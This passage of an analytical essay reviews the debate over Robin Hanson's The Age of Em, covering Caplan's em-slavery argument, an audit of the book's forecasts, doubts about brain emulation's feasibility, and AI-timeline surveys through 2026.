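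The population figures matter most, because Hanson had used them to argue that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and in South Carolina they were a majority. Still, no society in his review came near to enslaving everyone. The point about credit weakens his argument less, because a bank that lent to planters wouldn't necessarily have lent to slaves who wanted to buy their freedom. Hanson preferred another explanation anyway, that full control was especially productive on plantations, which is a partial concession to Caplan.

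### Caplan's five steps

Caplan answered on 19 July 2016. He said that Hanson had overstated his position, which was that a large majority of ems would probably be slaves in effect, with "little human personality". His argument ran as follows:

1. Most people won't see ems as human, so their laws won't either.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest will guide them, and slavery will be an option.
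3. Barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is poor information about their ability, especially if owners can choose docile people.
4. Copying gives owners excellent information. They can make a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten all later copies with horrible pain unless they match it.
5. Human control will last, because treating ems better gets more expensive as the em economy grows, and ems bred for docility are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

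Caplan cited nothing for the third step, and it contradicts Hanson's reading of the research, in which owners also held back because of sabotage, escape and the need for initiative. The fourth step is convincing for short, repeated tasks, where each copy faces the same conditions as the test copies. In an August comment under Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that this step fails for jobs that vary or last a long time. A human owner who checked on an ordinary em once a day would see it only once every three or four years of the em's life, a gap he compared to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. Owners would therefore need em managers, and McCluskey expected those managers to feel empathy for em workers, as human managers do for human workers.

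Caplan added that he doesn't think ems would be conscious. If he is right, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, humans would be rich and safe, and the outcome would be great. One reader objected that testing ems by torture makes sense only if they are conscious. But an em would respond to a threat as the original person would, whether or not it felt anything. Caplan's view of consciousness mostly affects how bad the outcome he forecasts would be. It affects the forecast's accuracy only through the first step, and only if most people come to share his view.

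### Hanson tries to state Caplan's view

Later in July the two men discussed this over lunch, and in *My Caplan Turing Test* Hanson tried to describe Caplan's position well enough for Caplan to accept it. Its core claim was that sympathy, even between strangers, has a huge influence on how societies turn out. Caplan marked this correct. Hanson drew nine consequences from it, of which Caplan marked two correct, five partly correct and two incorrect. Caplan denied that without sympathy the United States would enslave Canada tomorrow, because there are practical reasons not to. He also denied that without sympathy most people alive would be slaves, because that would take many wars that ended in total defeat.

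Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about why some slaves were treated better. Hanson thought that slaves in complex jobs got milder treatment because harshness would have made them less productive. Caplan thought that domestic slaves benefited from the sympathy of people who saw them every day, and artisans from their owners' ignorance of how much they could produce. Copying would give owners better information about what ems can produce, which would make harshness profitable if Caplan is right about artisans, but not if Hanson is right. Neither offered evidence that would distinguish the two explanations.

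Caplan expected people to treat ems worse than other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He supported this with episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people lose sympathy for a human-looking figure once they learn it is a machine. One reader pointed out that this is extremely weak evidence and that other stories show the reverse.

Caplan said that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend resources on scaring them, and that this is why owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson replied on 28 July that docility could outweigh other traits only if rebellion were frequent and costly. Owners would then have to put up with rebellions or choose people so docile that they were bad at creative work, and either would put slaves at a disadvantage to free workers. This is a good argument if very docile people are less creative, but Hanson based that claim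 on his impression of today's best workers and didn't cite a study.

Low em wages give a reason to doubt mass slavery that doesn't depend on anyone's personality. Caplan had marked correct the claim that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would have earned as free workers, because the threat to quit has "massive distributional effects". That is plausible where wages are far above subsistence, but Hanson's guess for ems is only 10% above it. If an em costs $100 to run and earns $110, an owner who took everything would gain $10. A fall in output of about 9% would cancel that gain, even before any spending on monitoring. A commenter under a later post by Hanson made the related point that an employer gains little by choosing people too meek to ask for more, since ems must accept the market wage or not exist.

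### The five-page audit

Caplan's test of five random pages was the only attempt to score the book. He used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, which came from three of the book's six sections. On Bet On It, he judged 23 quotations from those pages, admitted that he didn't quite know how to score the result, and settled on 80% wrong.

In his own count, Hanson set aside four quotations: one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, one where they disagreed about the word "participate", and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19, which made Hanson 63% wrong. Six of the 12 rejections came from seeing ems as robot-like, and without those, Hanson said, he would be only 31% wrong. That figure counts all six as correct, whereas leaving them out gives 46%.

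| Way of counting | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only clear acceptances, all quotations | 19 | 23 | 83% |
| Credit only clear acceptances, after Hanson's exclusions | 15 | 19 | 79% |
| Count the four excluded quotations as wrong | 16 | 23 | 70% |
| Hanson's count | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Leave out the six "robot-like" rejections | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Count those six as correct | 6 | 19 | 32% |

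Caplan's 80% is less arbitrary than it looks. He marked three of the seven forecasts he accepted "Very vague, but ok", and giving no credit for vague forecasts produces a figure very close to his. One of Hanson's exclusions is also doubtful. Hanson says Caplan misread a passage about city sizes as a forecast that nations would merge, but the passage does say that nations and cities would merge.

Nearly half of the forecasts on these pages depended on em personality, though Hanson had maintained that most of the book hardly does. Besides the six rejections Hanson counted, Caplan rejected a forecast about product variety partly because he expected robot-like ems, and another about human wealth because he expected ems to own nothing. He also accepted one forecast on the condition that ems were robot-like. Excluding these nine, Caplan rejected four of the remaining ten forecasts.

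The sample is too small to settle much. Even if the 19 judgements were independent, 12 wrong would be consistent with Caplan rejecting anywhere from about 41% to 81% of the claims in the sections he sampled. They weren't independent, since four of the five verdicts on page 304 depend on a single assumption about em personality, and Caplan also chose which sentences to quote. Judging more pages would narrow the range but would still measure only how much of the book Caplan believes. Hanson had asked how well his forecasts follow from accepted academic theory, and he would have needed more judges to find out.

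## Expert opinion and technical progress: would brain emulation work, and would AI come first?

Caplan argued mostly about what an em world would be like, though he thought ems were very unlikely to arrive within a century. Other critics challenged Hanson's premise that a computer model of a scanned brain would work and that someone would build one before anyone reached human-level AI by other means.

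### Do the molecules matter?

The physicist Richard Jones, who also doubted that social science could predict so far ahead, thought emulation would not be possible any time soon. He argued that because the brain evolved and was not designed, we can't expect it to have a digital layer like a computer's. Engineers design transistors so that small variations in voltage make no difference, and a program depends only on the ones and zeros. A laptop can therefore run an old console's games without simulating the console's atoms. Without such a layer, a brain emulation might need a molecularly accurate model of how the brain develops and rewires itself.

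Hanson replied that brain scientists do see familiar design principles in brains, even though brains evolved. He named no such scientists. Even if they do see these principles, that doesn't show which details of a brain an emulation can leave out, just as knowing that the heart is a pump doesn't show which of its molecules a simulation can leave out.

Jones's argument isn't conclusive either. Evolution doesn't guarantee a clean layer, but there may be one anyway, or something close enough. Brains keep working while their cells replace most of their proteins, so they can't depend on the exact state of every molecule. How much detail can be left out of a model is an empirical question, and in 2016 nobody knew the answer. Alexander listed some of the unknowns on Slate Star Codex: how much small molecules and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) matter, and which processes are local.

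In June 2016, in a futurist mailing list thread titled *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson discussed whether anyone could redesign the brain and compared it to "spaghetti object code", meaning a tangled old program that survives only in the form the machine runs, not the form its programmers wrote. Rafal Smigrodzki had objected that brains are modular. He argued that an implant with a few hundred electrodes can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb, so future scientists should be able to separate the useful parts of a mind from the rest. Hanson answered that one such result doesn't show brains to be any more modular than most software.

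The two positions are compatible, because people can copy and run a program they don't understand. But object code is the kind of layer that Jones thought a brain might lack, so Hanson's analogy assumes the disputed point.

Anders Sandberg, a friendlier critic who had himself worked on the feasibility of emulation, wrote in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that there are fairly strong arguments that emulation is feasible, but that Hanson had spent too little effort on them. He thought this made the book look a bit too much like what Nordmann, a critic of speculative ethics, called "if-then ethics", which assumes something outrageous and then works out what follows. The complaint applies to Hanson's unconditional claim that the book would usefully inform at least 10% of futures, but not to his conditional forecasts.

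### Imperfect emulations

Calum Chace, who also writes books on the future of AI, expected a series of approximations to the person scanned, while Hanson seemed to expect near-perfect copies very quickly. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson agreed that imperfect emulations would come first, but said the em era starts only when ems are cheaper than humans for most jobs. He pointed out that people on recreational drugs are quite good emulations of their sober selves, yet are worth much less at most jobs.

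This is a good answer to Chace, but it weakens the claim that ems will come first. If an emulation earns almost nothing until it is nearly perfect, someone has to pay for decades of scanning and modelling before making a sale. A year earlier, in a May 2015 George Mason University grant proposal titled *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, Hanson had proposed a three-year study of a future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools. He wrote that such software has far more economic value below the human level than partial emulations do, and concluded that the arrival of software AI would be easier to forecast. It would also be easier to fund, since developers could pay for each step with earnings from the last.

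Chace also called it dogmatic to insist that AI was making only modest advances and would produce little of interest before uploading arrived. Hanson replied that expecting uploading first is no more dogmatic than expecting AI first, which is true but gives no reason to prefer his order.

### 5–10% in twenty years

Hanson's evidence about whether brain emulation or AI would come first came from asking people. In his 2012 post *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own part of AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He kept asking experienced researchers he met the same question, and added their answers to the post until September 2017.

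At 5% to 10% of the distance every twenty years, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because most subfields would have to reach human level first. He expected ems in about a century, and in his summary of the book, other AI is less than halfway to human level when they arrive.

The method has some merit, since researchers presumably know the past of their own subfield better than they know when a machine will be able to do everything. Hanson also asked about each field as people conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the successes afterwards. But the answers varied widely. Wendy Hall said computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way to human level, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Boi Faltings said constraint satisfaction had passed human level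 before the twenty years began.

Alexander objected that Hanson was setting aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations. Hanson admitted that researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years. In his review, Peter McCluskey had already listed the late arrival of ordinary AI among the assumptions he found most uncertain. He took up Alexander's complaint in *AGI Timelines* (2016), where he called the assumption one of the book's most important.

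The published surveys were less reliable than Alexander implied. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed them in 2016 and found that most had polled people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people who weren't selected by an objective rule. It gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of the last group. Only one survey, which polled the hundred most cited AI researchers, avoided all three problems.

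A better test came later. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, and one part of the survey used a version of Hanson's own question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated both sets of answers to human-level AI (HLAI) in the same way:

| Who answered | Number | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
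|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson had suggested that experience explained the gap, and it does explain part of it. The eight most experienced people, a tiny sample, give 142 years, which would still put ems first if ems took a century. Long-serving researchers may also give longer times because most of the progress was recent. Someone who started in 1990 saw slow years that someone who started in 2011 missed.

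Two-thirds of respondents in the larger survey said progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's sample, four people said progress was accelerating, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing. One of his later entries is from Henry Kautz, who told him in April 2016 that progress in language processing had noticeably sped up in the previous five years.

Acceleration would greatly shorten this kind of estimate. If a field covers 5% of the distance in its first twenty years and its progress then doubles every twenty years, the remaining 95% takes about 68 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. AI would then arrive before Hanson's ems.

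### No survey of neuroscientists

Alexander's best objection was that Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when scanning and simulation would be ready. Alexander wrote that the book cites a few hopeful articles by futurists for its one-century estimate. A claim about whether brain emulation or AI will come first needs comparable evidence on both. Hanson could have gotten it the obvious way, by asking people who model brains how far they had come in twenty years.

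Brain modellers might have given discouraging answers. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Alexander noted that thirty years later OpenWorm, the leading attempt to simulate the animal, was still reluctant to make bold claims about how closely its model resembled real behaviour. He also cited the failure of a $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain. One possible defence is that few people work on emulating worms because emulated worms are worth very little. Even so, if brain modellers had reported 1% progress in twenty years, the arithmetic Hanson applied to AI would have put ems two thousand years away.

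Alexander also objected that even if the 5–10% figure was right about the past, a richer world would put more resources into AI research. Hanson had argued in the book that more funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it related crop yields to government spending on agricultural research. He added that private research funding usually has a much larger effect.

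His last argument was that engineers have usually built machines without copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and power stations burn coal without imitating the chemistry of cells. Each of these machines has one narrow function, and a machine that does most human jobs is much harder to build. But the examples do show that copying an organism is often harder than designing a machine another way, even when a working specimen is available.

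### What Hanson answered

In his reply to Alexander's review, Hanson called the likelihood of the scenario an "auxiliary" topic on which he claimed less expertise, then responded only on the value of em lives. He did not address, in that reply or in his replies to Jones and Chace, the absence of neuroscientists.

Hanson returned to timing in a separate post, which answered the objection that even if ems came first, they would invent ordinary AI within hours. He reasoned that three centuries of AI progress at the old rate correspond to twenty doublings of the economy, at fifteen years each. If ems arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain. At one doubling a month, those would take ten months, or at least ten centuries of experience for fast ems, which he thought long enough for an era worth studying. He doubted that huge teams of em researchers would shorten it much, because in some measured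 cases progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers.

This is a pretty good reply to the "within hours" objection, but it doesn't answer Alexander's, because it takes the three centuries for granted. If AI was only forty years away, fewer than three doublings remained, and ems would have to arrive within that time to come first. The square root rule doesn't support the estimate either, because a hundredfold increase in researchers would still make progress ten times as fast, cutting 380 years to 38. Hanson answered people who thought recent AI was different by saying that he remembered earlier demonstrations that had been just as impressive for their time.

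### Ems and AI in late 2026

Brain mapping has advanced considerably since Alexander's review. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

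A map is also not an emulation, as the worm shows, and no em in Hanson's sense exists. Shiu and colleagues' *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a model built from the fly's wiring, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which start feeding. Because the model doesn't simulate molecules, this is some evidence against Jones, but only for simple responses. Its connections are fixed, so it can't learn, and an em that couldn't learn would be useless in most jobs.

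Meanwhile, AI has started to do the sort of work Hanson had in mind for ems. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on its high-effort setting. The index covers only projects that people can do remotely on a computer, so this isn't AI's share of all paid work. But such projects are relevant to ems because Hanson expected them to do most of their work in virtual reality.

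Hanson's claim that ems will come before AI is almost certainly wrong. At his steady rate, AI should have covered another 2.5–5% of the distance to human ability in the ten years since the book came out. It is hard to think of a sensible measure by which it covered so little. Even the optimists were sometimes too cautious. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but students were handing in essays by ChatGPT before the end of 2022. For ems to come first now, AI would have to stall just short of doing most jobs and stay there while researchers progressed from emulating fly brains to emulating human ones.

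Hanson has moved towards a claim that doesn't depend on whether emulation or AI comes first. *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, from August 2017, argued that artificial software beats brains partly because it runs on hardware that keeps improving, and that once brain software can run on the same hardware, the two will compete only on quality. Hanson had polled his Twitter followers, and only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds. Most of those who expected it to lose thought that wholly new kinds of software would appear, which Hanson attributed to a general belief in change rather than any specific reason. Large language models have since given that belief a good deal of support.

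In a later post he argued that ems would be so much cheaper than humans that they would take back many jobs humans had already lost to computers, and that the book would remain fairly relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. He raised to 80% his estimate of the chance that it would prove a useful guide, with no assumptions granted. He offered to bet at even odds but did not specify the share of income, "X", that would settle the bet.

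Hanson was confident largely because he thought it crazy to expect one team to discover a few key insights and suddenly outdo everyone else. He has been right about that so far, since several companies have advanced at a similar pace. But AI could overtake emulation without any team pulling far ahead, as long as it improved much faster than 5–10% every twenty years. If ems arrive decades from now, they will compete with AI that has improved all that time. Running on the same chips won't help ems if the AI does the work better or needs fewer chips.

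By 2023 Hanson no longer insisted on ems in his general forecasts. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a critique by a writer much more worried about AI, quotes him as expecting an economy dominated by AI within the next few centuries, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". In the August 2025 podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he explained how AI could make programmers richer by expanding the demand for software, and warned that a falling population might stall innovation. Neither statement is an explicit withdrawal of his earlier view on whether ems or other forms of AI would arrive first, but the 2023 one leaves the order open.
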